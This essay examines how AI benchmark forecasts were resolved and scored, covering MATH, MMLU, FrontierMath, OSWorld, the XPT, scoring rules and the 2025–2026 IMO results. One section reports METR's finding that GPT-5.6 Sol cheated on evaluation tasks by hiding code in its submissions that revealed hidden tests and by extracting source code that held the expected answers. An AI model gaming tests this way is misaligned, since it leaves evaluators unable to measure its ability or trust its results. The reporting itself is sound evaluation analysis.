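Hypermind's forecasters expected 72.5% on MMLU for June 2023, 5 points above the published record, and the result was 86.4%. If they had added the same 5 points to a starting score of 74.2%, they would have forecast 79.2% and missed by 7.2 points instead of 13.9. At resolution, the gap between the recorded score and the best achievable score seems to have been small. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* also resolved at 86.4%, GPT-4's score with five worked examples. Steinhardt knew of several methods that looked likely to improve that score, but nobody had formally documented them for MMLU. When Google later tried its elaborate voting procedure on GPT-4, the score rose only to 87.3%.

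The outdated record could therefore explain almost half of Hypermind's MMLU miss in 2023. The forecasters are still partly at fault, because they could have found the gap by comparing the two published papers, as Steinhardt did.

The survey that produced the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. It was run by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey's materials gave 35% as the record on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The materials mistakenly left out a test by the US government's AI Safety Institute, in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same improvement, the median forecast would have been 72%, and the miss would have been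 10 points instead of 20.

According to Epoch AI, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since these might suggest that a model was dangerous. That expectation was wrong, so their forecasts could be too low even if they had judged the models' hacking ability correctly.

Old tests have the opposite problem, because the gap grows once developers lose interest. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* covers only the 1,324 hardest of MATH's 5,000 test problems, because models had not yet saturated them. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its MATH benchmark. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects scores, still listed OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, as the leader on MATH with 97.9%. Much stronger models have come out since, so o3-mini probably still leads because few developers report MATH scores anymore.

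Steinhardt's MATH question shows how this affects resolution. Metaculus gives no resolved value for the forecast date after June 2023. The last date passed in June 2025, and Metaculus scheduled its resolution for that August, but it was still unresolved in October. There is therefore no official number to compare with the forecasts for those years.

### The results behind the XPT findings

The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary gives the probability each XPT group assigned to the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY outcomes, but not the scores, the models that achieved them or the cut-off date. It refers readers to the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for those details.

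For MATH, the missing details matter little to the overall finding. The obvious candidates for the record are the 94.8% that Metaculus used for January 2025 and o3-mini's 97.9%, which would count only if the cut-off was later. Both are far above the AI experts' median of 80%. But the experts' 95th percentile was 95%, so 94.8% falls just inside their range and 97.9% falls outside it.

On MMLU, the testing method could change the result by several points, as it did for Gemini Ultra. QuALITY is the hardest case to check. The Metaculus crowd overestimated the score on the harder part of QuALITY, while XPT participants underestimated the QuALITY result, so the two questions must have differed in their forecasters, their scoring or the part of the test they covered. The summary alone doesn't show which of these explains the opposite errors.

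### Developers' scores and outside tests

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The previous record was 2%. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%.

Developers can get higher scores than outside testers because they know their model best, can build a scaffold for it and can spend more on computing. OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and, as Binksmith and colleagues note, had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. This access is a reason to want an outside test, though it doesn't show that o3 was trained on them. But outside testers can understate a model's ability if their setup is poor.

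The difference makes the AI Digest survey harder to interpret. Its median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which nearly matched the result of 40.7%. Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement started from OpenAI's result, which the survey entered as 24% and marked as unconfirmed because of doubts about cost, but the final value came from Epoch AI's tests. If OpenAI's method still added about 6 points a year later, the comparable result would have been 47%. If it raised the score by a third, as it did for o3, the result would have been about 54%. Forecasters who had OpenAI's kind of test in mind may therefore have been 7 to 14 points too low, in addition to any effect of FrontierMath's faulty problems.

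The same difference arose in Manifold's market *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*. In November 2025, less than two months before the market ended, its creator realised that the rules did not settle whether to use Epoch AI's tests or the highest reported score. One trader had assumed the latter. If the two sources disagreed, the creator planned to let someone uninvolved guess which model was really the best.

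Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* used the AI Digest as its source, but it was unclear which scores the AI Digest would accept. An earlier market had paid out on a score above 30% after OpenAI announced 32% from its own tests. One trader warned that Manifold might have to reverse that decision if the AI Digest did not accept OpenAI's score.

An outside test may also depend on the developer. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. Deep Think set a record of 29% on the main part of FrontierMath, which is lower than the 32% OpenAI announced for its own model. Which company led therefore depends on whether OpenAI's own figure counts.

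### Changed tasks, missing tasks and repeated attempts

OSWorld tests whether a model can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes, reports that its maintainers changed most of the tasks in a July 2025 update and changed the instructions for 10% of the tasks in later updates. Another 10% rely on live data from the web, so their difficulty can change without an update.

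The AI Digest survey gave 24.5% as the OSWorld record at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. Epoch AI first put the actual record at 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the miss from 6.3 points to 12.6. The revised score is just above the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved, but the students worked on the original tasks, so the comparison is poor evidence that AI has caught up with them.

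METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Survey respondents forecast the best average score over the original seven tasks. Their median forecast was 1.1. The resolved value was 1.13, but it covers only five of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved that score, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.

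Leaving out two tasks could have moved the score in either direction. Gemini would have needed to average about 1.03 on the missing two for its average over all seven to reach 1.1. The tasks' estimated maximum scores also vary widely, from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 for five, depending on which two are missing. The close match between forecast and result is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters judged progress correctly.

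The survey's treatment of repeated attempts also varied by benchmark. On RE-Bench, it counted the best of 128 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the total cost stayed below that of human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, it counted only single attempts, so Binksmith and colleagues excluded OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, which they describe as a best-of-five result.

These rules are more consistent than they look. A RE-Bench task might be to make a program run faster, and a user can time all 128 versions and keep the fastest. Hidden tests decide whether a SWE-bench solution passes, and a programmer fixing a real bug doesn't have them. Using those tests to pick the best of five attempts would give the model help that no user could.

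Even so, the excluded score may have influenced the forecasts. Epoch AI's review of the survey lists 71.7% as the SWE-bench record after the o3 announcement, and some respondents started from about 72%. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%. Anyone who started almost 10 points too high would easily overshoot, and the median forecast of 88% was 7.1 points above the result. But other respondents started from 55%, an older record in the survey's first version, so the higher starting point can't fully explain the overshoot.

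### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

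GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

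| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under the standard rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is at least 24 times as long and far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

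Each way of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a problem. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating. Leaving them out left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The standard value could also be too high if METR failed to detect some of the cheating. METR adds that the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference may come from the test itself.

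The intervals for the first two treatments overlap between 13 and 40 hours, so the true value may lie there, but METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

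## How the choice of result changes a forecaster's score

The choice of result can decide which forecaster looks best. The official result for the June 2023 MATH record was 69.6%. GPT-4 had also reached 78.2% with a judge model, but that score did not count because of how OpenAI had trained the judge. The table compares three median forecasts with both results. A positive miss means the forecaster underestimated the score.

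| Forecaster | Median forecast | Miss against 69.6% | Miss against 78.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73.0% | −3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 points | +14.1 points |
| Metaculus crowd | 76.3% | −6.7 points | +1.9 points |

The Metaculus crowd ranks last under the official result but first under the alternative result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus and Steinhardt made the best-calibrated forecasts in this contest and that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the most. The MMLU results support that ranking, but the official MATH result for 2023 does not.

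Medians also leave out how confident each forecaster was, which scoring rules take into account. Someone who gave 76% as a rough guess made a smaller mistake than someone who was nearly certain of it.

### The log score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln p

A forecaster who gave the outcome 80% gets −0.22, and one who gave it 10% gets −2.30. Higher scores are better. A benchmark result can take any value in a range, so the score uses f(x), the probability density at the result x, instead of p. This density is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to the one-point interval around the result.

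The log score penalizes confident mistakes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts another 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes into account how far the forecast was from the result:

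CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is z or lower. H(z) is 0 below the actual result and 1 at or above it, which is the curve a perfect forecast would have. A lower CRPS is better. The CRPS has the same unit as the benchmark, and if a forecaster names a single number with complete certainty, it equals the absolute error in points.

The log score and the CRPS can differ on how bad a forecast was. Suppose two people forecast 12.7% for MATH in June 2022, as Hypermind's forecasters did, and both use normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 20. When the result comes in at 50.3%, their log scores are −30.8 and −5.7, and their CRPS values are 34.8 and 26.8. The narrow forecast scores worse under both rules, but the gap is much larger under the log score.

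Metaculus prevents such extremely low scores by adding a small uniform probability to every forecast. On a question with a range of 0 to 100, this would keep the narrow forecaster's log score from falling below about −9.2.

### The crowd's MATH forecast under three results

For June 2023, Metaculus displays a lower quartile of 70.71%, a median of 76.3% and an upper quartile of 79.53%. Scoring the forecast requires a full distribution, not just these three numbers. One simple distribution that matches them joins halves of two normal curves at the median, each holding 50% of the probability, with a standard deviation of 8.29 percentage points below the median and 4.79 above it.

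| Result counted | Percentile of the forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6% (official) | 21st | −3.36 | 3.6 points |
| 78.2% (judge model) | 65th | −2.56 | 1.8 points |
| 84.3% (running code, published too late) | 95th | −3.88 | 5.9 points |

Scoring the forecast against 78.2% instead of 69.6% makes its probability density at the result 2.2 times as high and halves its CRPS. The density ratio depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. It is 2.9 with a three-term metalog, a smoother curve through the same quartiles.

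The official result is not a serious failure for the crowd under either rule, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see results at or below the 21st percentile about one time in five. But the change in score is large by Metaculus' standards. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range, and the published limits for continuous questions imply that it multiplies differences in log score by 50. Changing the result from 69.6% to 78.2% would therefore add about 40 points to the crowd's score, compared with a median Baseline score of 14 on continuous questions in November 2023.

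The crowd's official Baseline score was 7.1, slightly better than chance. Its Peer score, which compares it with the individual forecasters, was 6.7. Both scores are averages over the question's lifetime, so readers cannot recalculate them from the displayed quartiles alone.

Metaculus gives no date for those quartiles. The median of 76.3% would fit July 17, 2022, when the crowd was a little more optimistic than Steinhardt, whose median was 73%. It would also fit June 2023, by which time OpenAI's researchers had published scores of both 69.6% and 78.2%. Each quartile is about a point above one of these scores. If the forecast is that late, part of its spread may reflect doubt about which score would count, and the 6.7-point miss would be mostly a wrong guess about that. If it dates from 2022, it was a good forecast of what GPT-4 could do a year later.

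### Forecasts made when the answer is public

Metaculus' other MATH question asked for the best score by 2025. It opened on December 13, 2021, when the record was about 7%, and closed on January 1, 2025, the same day it resolved. The Metaculus crowd's displayed forecast is 95%, and the result was 94.8%. This close match is almost no evidence of foresight, because a forecaster could look up the record shortly before the question closed and enter it.

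Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which use only the forecast at a chosen time. For this one it chose December 15, 2021, two days after the question opened. The spot score therefore tests whether people could predict the result three years ahead, although such an early forecast may reflect the views of only a few users.

Its ordinary scores are averages over time. Each forecast is weighted by how long it stood, and any period before a user's first forecast scores 0. The question was open for about 1,115 days, and Minerva's 50.3% appeared after 199 of them. The period before Minerva therefore makes up at most 18% of the average, even though forecasts from that period are the ones that would show whether anybody expected the jump.

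In a discussion of Metaculus' record on AI, Muehlbacher pointed out that many AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Scores taken at closing therefore compare AI forecasts made a year in advance with forecasts on other topics made shortly before resolution. Muehlbacher thought time-averaged scores would be more informative. They are fairer in this respect, but they still combine early foresight with late updating, so a forecaster can score well by updating quickly without anticipating anything.

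Questions with a deadline have another timing problem. Suppose a question opens at the start of 2022, asks whether AI will reach 90% on a test before 2030, and resolves "yes" after three years. Metaculus scores the remaining five years as zero. A forecaster who said 80% throughout would get a Baseline score of 68 for the first three years, but an average of 25.5 over all eight.

The zeros are there because such a question can resolve early only as "yes", so without them people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at the start and lowering their forecast later, whatever they believed. But the rule also means a low score on a milestone that AI reached early doesn't imply a bad forecast.

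### Knowing a result before the public

Some forecasters also know unpublished results. The participant who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score skipped that question, and readers of Steinhardt's review then argued briefly about insider trading. One wrote that it is welcome in a prediction market because it makes the forecasts more accurate. Another disagreed, saying that people who receive secret information from a company have a duty to that company not to reveal it, by betting or otherwise.

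An insider's score reflects access to unpublished results, which makes it harder to judge their skill as a forecaster. Someone who knew GPT-4's result in 2022 could have forecast MMLU almost perfectly without any special understanding of AI progress, so that success would be no reason to trust their forecast for 2040.

Insiders also lower other forecasters' Peer scores, because everyone's Peer scores always add up to zero. Suppose ten forecasters have equal log scores and an eleventh, who knows the answer, has a log score 2 higher. The insider gets a Peer score of +200 and each of the others gets −20, even though their forecasts are no worse than before.

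A crowd median loses little accuracy if one insider abstains, because a single extreme forecast barely moves it. A market loses more, because one well-funded insider can move the price a long way. In both settings, abstaining makes the forecasters' scores easier to compare. Organisers could instead let insiders take part, ask them to declare what they know and score them separately. That would depend on the insiders' honesty, and even declaring that a surprising result exists might breach a confidentiality agreement.

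### The averages from the XPT

In the most quoted summary of the XPT's AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%.

An average of this kind is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. The log score and the CRPS are proper. If a forecaster thinks a result has a 40% chance of falling in one range, 35% in a second and 25% in a third, stating those beliefs gives the actual range an expected probability of 34.5%. Claiming to be certain of the first range raises this to 40%. A group that overstates its confidence can therefore get a higher average than one that reports what it believes.

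The experts still rank ahead of the superforecasters under the log score in this case. If each group's four probabilities count as one set of forecasts, the average log score is −2.60 for the superforecasters and −1.55 for the experts, which correspond to typical probabilities of 7.5% and 21.2%. The experts' lead grows slightly, from 2.5 times the superforecasters' probability to 2.8 times.

The size of the probabilities depends on how the organisers divide the possible results into ranges. The crowd forecast for MATH in June 2023, with the shape fitted above, gives very different probabilities for the same official result of 69.6%:

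| How the outcome is described | Probability |
|---|---|
| Between 69% and 70% | 3.4% |
| Between 65% and 70% | 13.7% |
| Between 60% and 70% | 19.9% |
| 70% or lower | 22.4% |

The Institute's public summary does not give the score ranges behind its three benchmark probabilities. The superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH could be a poor forecast if it covers every score above some threshold, but a reasonable one if it covers a narrow band. The comparison between the groups is more reliable if both used the same ranges.

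Even a perfect forecaster often gives a low probability to what happens. Muehlbacher's example is the sum of two dice. One forecaster knows the exact odds, and another gives each of the eleven possible sums the same probability. The first does better on only two-thirds of throws. On the other third, the sum is one of the rarer ones, from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 12, and the second forecaster had given it a higher probability.

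Chance like this averages out over many questions, but the XPT averages cover only four. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that even telling a good forecast of 70% from a bad one of 60% takes many questions. If the true chance is 70% on every question, a forecaster who always says 60% will outscore one who always says 70% in about 35% of sets of four independent questions. Reducing that to 5% takes roughly 240 questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used 464 Metaculus questions to compare language models with human forecasters.

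Better language models also drove the outcomes of all four XPT questions. At a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes, four questions carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Metaculus gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason. The XPT averages give all four full weight, so they are good evidence that both groups missed one large development, but much weaker evidence about which group forecasts AI better in general.

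### Accuracy across the whole tournament

The experts' advantage disappears over the XPT's 38 scored questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

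The climate questions suggest one reason why the experts did better on AI. Both groups expected more progress in climate technology than occurred, and the experts expected the most:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

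The climate and AI experts were different people, but both groups forecast faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did. Optimism about one's own field would produce this pattern, and it would have helped the AI experts only because AI happened to improve quickly. The AI experts may also have understood language models better. Two climate questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they are a reason not to treat the 24.6% as proof of expertise.

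The participants' individual forecasts did not beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

Despite these results, a trend line might not have predicted the AI scores. On MATH, a trend drawn before Minerva would have started from about 7%, and one drawn after it from 50%, so the forecast depends more on the date of the last data point than on the method.

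Metaculus reports that its crowd clearly beat naive baselines on its own AI questions. On yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so always saying 50% gives 0.25. The crowd did better on questions with numerical answers, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Always saying 50% is much easier to beat than extending a trend, so these results don't contradict the XPT's.

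The Institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy in the XPT is therefore little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust, whichever results are used to score its four AI questions.

### Ways to settle disputed results

Organisers can reduce these problems by fixing detailed rules in advance. Everyone then forecasts the same quantity, and the resolver has less room to favour anyone. But nobody can write rules for methods that don't exist yet. Steinhardt's MATH rules, for example, did not mention calculators. Writing good rules also takes a lot of work, and Metaculus still annuls about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues.

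A forecasting question can name one evaluator, such as Epoch AI for FrontierMath, that can test every model in the same way. Nobody then has to choose among developers' own claims, but forecasters have to predict the evaluator's methods and budget as well as the models' ability. The evaluator may also skip the strongest model or stop running the benchmark before the question resolves.

Annulment cancels a question when the rules give no clear answer. This is fair to the individual forecaster, who is not penalized for someone else's bad wording. But it can distort a track record, because new methods cause many of the disputes and also produce sudden jumps in scores. Annulling every question disputed because of a new method would remove some of the largest underestimates and make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

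Resolvers can also fail to annul questions they should. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which language models write and resolve questions, and an expert forecaster checked 100 of its resolutions. The expert would have annulled three of the questions because the necessary data was unavailable, but the system annulled only one of them. If the same happened on a benchmark question, forecasters would receive a score for an outcome that nobody could establish.

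Reporting several results side by side loses the least information. METR did this when it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The resolver of a MATH question could likewise report the best score without tools, with tools and with any judge model. This usually adds little work. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55 for the hardest, though benchmark disputes can take much longer.

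The larger drawback is that there is no longer a single winner. If the organisers choose the main result afterwards, they can make almost any forecaster look good, as shown by the Metaculus crowd's move from last place to first. They can prevent this by naming the main result when the question opens and asking for a separate forecast of each of the others. Forecasters must then answer three questions instead of one, and because the answers are strongly correlated, the three provide only slightly more evidence about their skill. But the separate forecasts would show whether someone who was wrong about the official score had misjudged the models or the rules.

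## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, a test with new questions

Leaked questions can inflate a score on MATH or MMLU, but they are a poor explanation for a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its six problems are new each year, and contestants have to prove their answers.

### New problems and complete proofs

On each of two days, contestants get 4.5 hours to solve three problems. Human graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Epoch AI (2025) explains that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, so a lucky guess adds little to the score. Majority voting doesn't help either, because it needs short final answers.

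A language model can still have an advantage on new problems because problem writers sometimes take ideas from published research, which a model is much more likely than a student to have encountered. One problem in the 2025 USAMO, a US contest with the same format, was related to Gabriel graphs. According to Epoch AI, models identified the connection but still couldn't solve it.

A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* had a similar suspicion. They found Google's solution to the first problem of the 2025 IMO so neat that they wondered whether a nearly identical problem had appeared in the training data. Another reader didn't find it much neater than the obvious approach. Without the points for that problem, Google's system would have scored 28 instead of 35 and missed the gold medal, but it would still have had complete proofs of four other new problems.

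### The results of July 2025

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and explored several possible solutions in parallel. Google had trained it further on proofs and other multi-step problems, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

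OpenAI announced the same score on the same five problems for an experimental language model. Its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, according to The Express Tribune.

The two companies used different graders. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' work also graded Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. OpenAI didn't formally enter (Gizmodo, *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*). It had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently (Free Malaysia Today, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest*, 2025).

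The organisers confirmed only that Google's proofs were complete and correct. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar says the IMO cannot validate the companies' methods, how much computing they used, or whether humans were involved.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* is also sceptical about the grading. It describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. When coordinators mark students' work, they use confidential marking schemes and consult each other and the team leaders. This difference is a good reason to be careful with the word "official", but a weaker reason to doubt the proofs, because both companies published them. One reader checked the solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks on all three, although OpenAI's proof for problem 4 was roundabout.

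Unlike students, whose scores are published even when they are zero, companies can withhold bad results. Several companies tested models privately on the 2025 problems, so the two announced golds may be the best of a larger number of attempts.

### An unusually reachable gold medal

Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argued in August 2025 that the medals showed little about progress in AI's mathematical ability, because that year's mix of problems happened to be uninformative. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on the MOHS scale. The ratings are subjective, but Chen is highly respected in the olympiad world.

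| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, so anyone who solves five must solve at least one hard one. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. He rated the sixth 50, a rating he had given to only two other IMO problems in that period. No language model found even the right final answer to the sixth problem. Taken at face value, the results placed AI's ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". Burnham argued that earlier systems had already shown that AI could solve easy and medium problems.

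He compared the five solved problems with what AI had done before:

- In 2024, Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved an IMO problem with a rating of 40.
- In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem with a rating of 30.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use, solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO in one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

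Burnham also read the proofs. Problem 3, the hardest the systems solved, gives a condition that holds for every pair of positive integers. The solver can substitute different values, and trying prime numbers soon leads to the solution. Both systems took this standard route. Burnham found nothing in any of the five proofs that needed the creativity he had hoped to see.

The weak point in this argument is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest by Chen's rating, at 5, yet no public model solved it in tests by Balunovic and colleagues, where such models scored below 40% overall. A person can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which quickly reduces the problem to a small case. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step. Burnham guesses that they simply had more computing time,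 which would have helped them solve a problem that the public models could not.

His own forecasts also suggest that the result was more informative than he later claimed. Shortly before the contest, he gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Two language models then solved problem 3. He missed this largely because the problem was rated easier than he had expected for that position. He had been much less sceptical about AI in general, and had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. The medals were therefore a bigger surprise about language models than about AI as a whole.

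### Five proofs without a gap

Burnham concedes that the systems were more reliable than earlier ones. Each had one submission per problem and produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps. Computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, but mathematicians have clear standards for judging them, so the result may also matter for other work that is hard to check. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model detected that it had no correct answer to problem 6.

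If a system had an independent 80% chance of proving each of the five problems correctly, it would get all five right in only 33% of contests. At 95% per problem, it would do so in 77%. Two such systems would both succeed 11% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The two golds are therefore evidence of high reliability on these problems, though weaker evidence if other companies tried and failed in private.

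This reliability may come partly from elicitation. In the tests of public models, each attempt was the winner of a knockout tournament in which the model compared 32 solutions. The testers said this improved the results considerably. Burnham also mentions a UCLA professor's claim to have got a gold-level result from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold and no extra training. Nobody had independently verified the claim, and a commenter on the coordinator's account said the prompts included hints, such as using induction on problem 1, which would make the exam easier.

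### Little news in 2025, but a large miss since 2022

Burnham's argument is about what people learned in July 2025. It doesn't justify the 2.3% chance of gold that the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022.

AI almost reached the gold cutoff in 2024, on a set of problems that was not easy. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points, and the cutoff was 29, according to Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*. The systems had advantages over the students, since experts translated the problems into formal languages and the systems ran for two to three days. But they solved a problem that almost no student could. Anyone who thought in 2022 that AI was many years from solving such problems was already wrong in 2024, even though no system had reached gold.

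In OpenAI's announcement, Alexander Wei also gave a rough idea of AI's progress by estimating that a top human needs about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. When the XPT ended in October 2022, the best system still failed about half of the MATH problems. Wei, who had been Steinhardt's doctoral student, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

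Some people gave AI better odds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of success at the IMO, and Christiano gave it a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

### The XPT question and unofficial entries

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describes the XPT outcome as "gold-level performance at the IMO", a score that would have earned a student a gold medal. Neither OpenAI's system nor Google's was an official contestant, so a rule that required an actual medal would have excluded both. A rule that required grading by IMO coordinators would have excluded OpenAI's result but accepted Google's, unless it also required the normal marking procedure. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on accepting OpenAI's own graders.

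Other possible conditions matter more. If only publicly available models had counted, neither result would have qualified in July 2025. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required the AI to work under the students' time limits but let it read the problems and write the proofs in either formal or ordinary language. It also required reliable publications to report the result within a month. Because of the time limit, AlphaProof's 2024 performance would not have qualified even with one more point.

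The score needed for gold also adds chance, because it depends on how well the students do. Between 2020 and 2025 it ranged from 24 to 35. Both companies scored exactly 35 in the year with the highest cutoff, so one lost point would have meant silver. A forecaster can't predict the cutoff years in advance, and it has little to do with AI's ability.

### Perfect scores on the 2026 problems

The 2026 contest in Shanghai can be used to check whether AI could also handle harder problems. The gold cutoff fell to 29 points. Even on the UK team, which came equal eighth, only one of the six members solved problem 3, and only that student solved problem 6 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026). Three members did well on problems 1, 4 and 5 but got almost nothing on the others, and each finished with 22 points and a bronze medal. An AI system with the same scores would have missed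 gold by seven points.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their systems had solved all six problems. Xiaohongshu says in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, that the rules banned human help, and that its solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

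Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), a Romanian news report, also treats both scores as officially graded. But the quoted statements come from the companies, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's score. So the perfect scores are less well supported than Google's 35 points, though there is no particular reason to think they are wrong.

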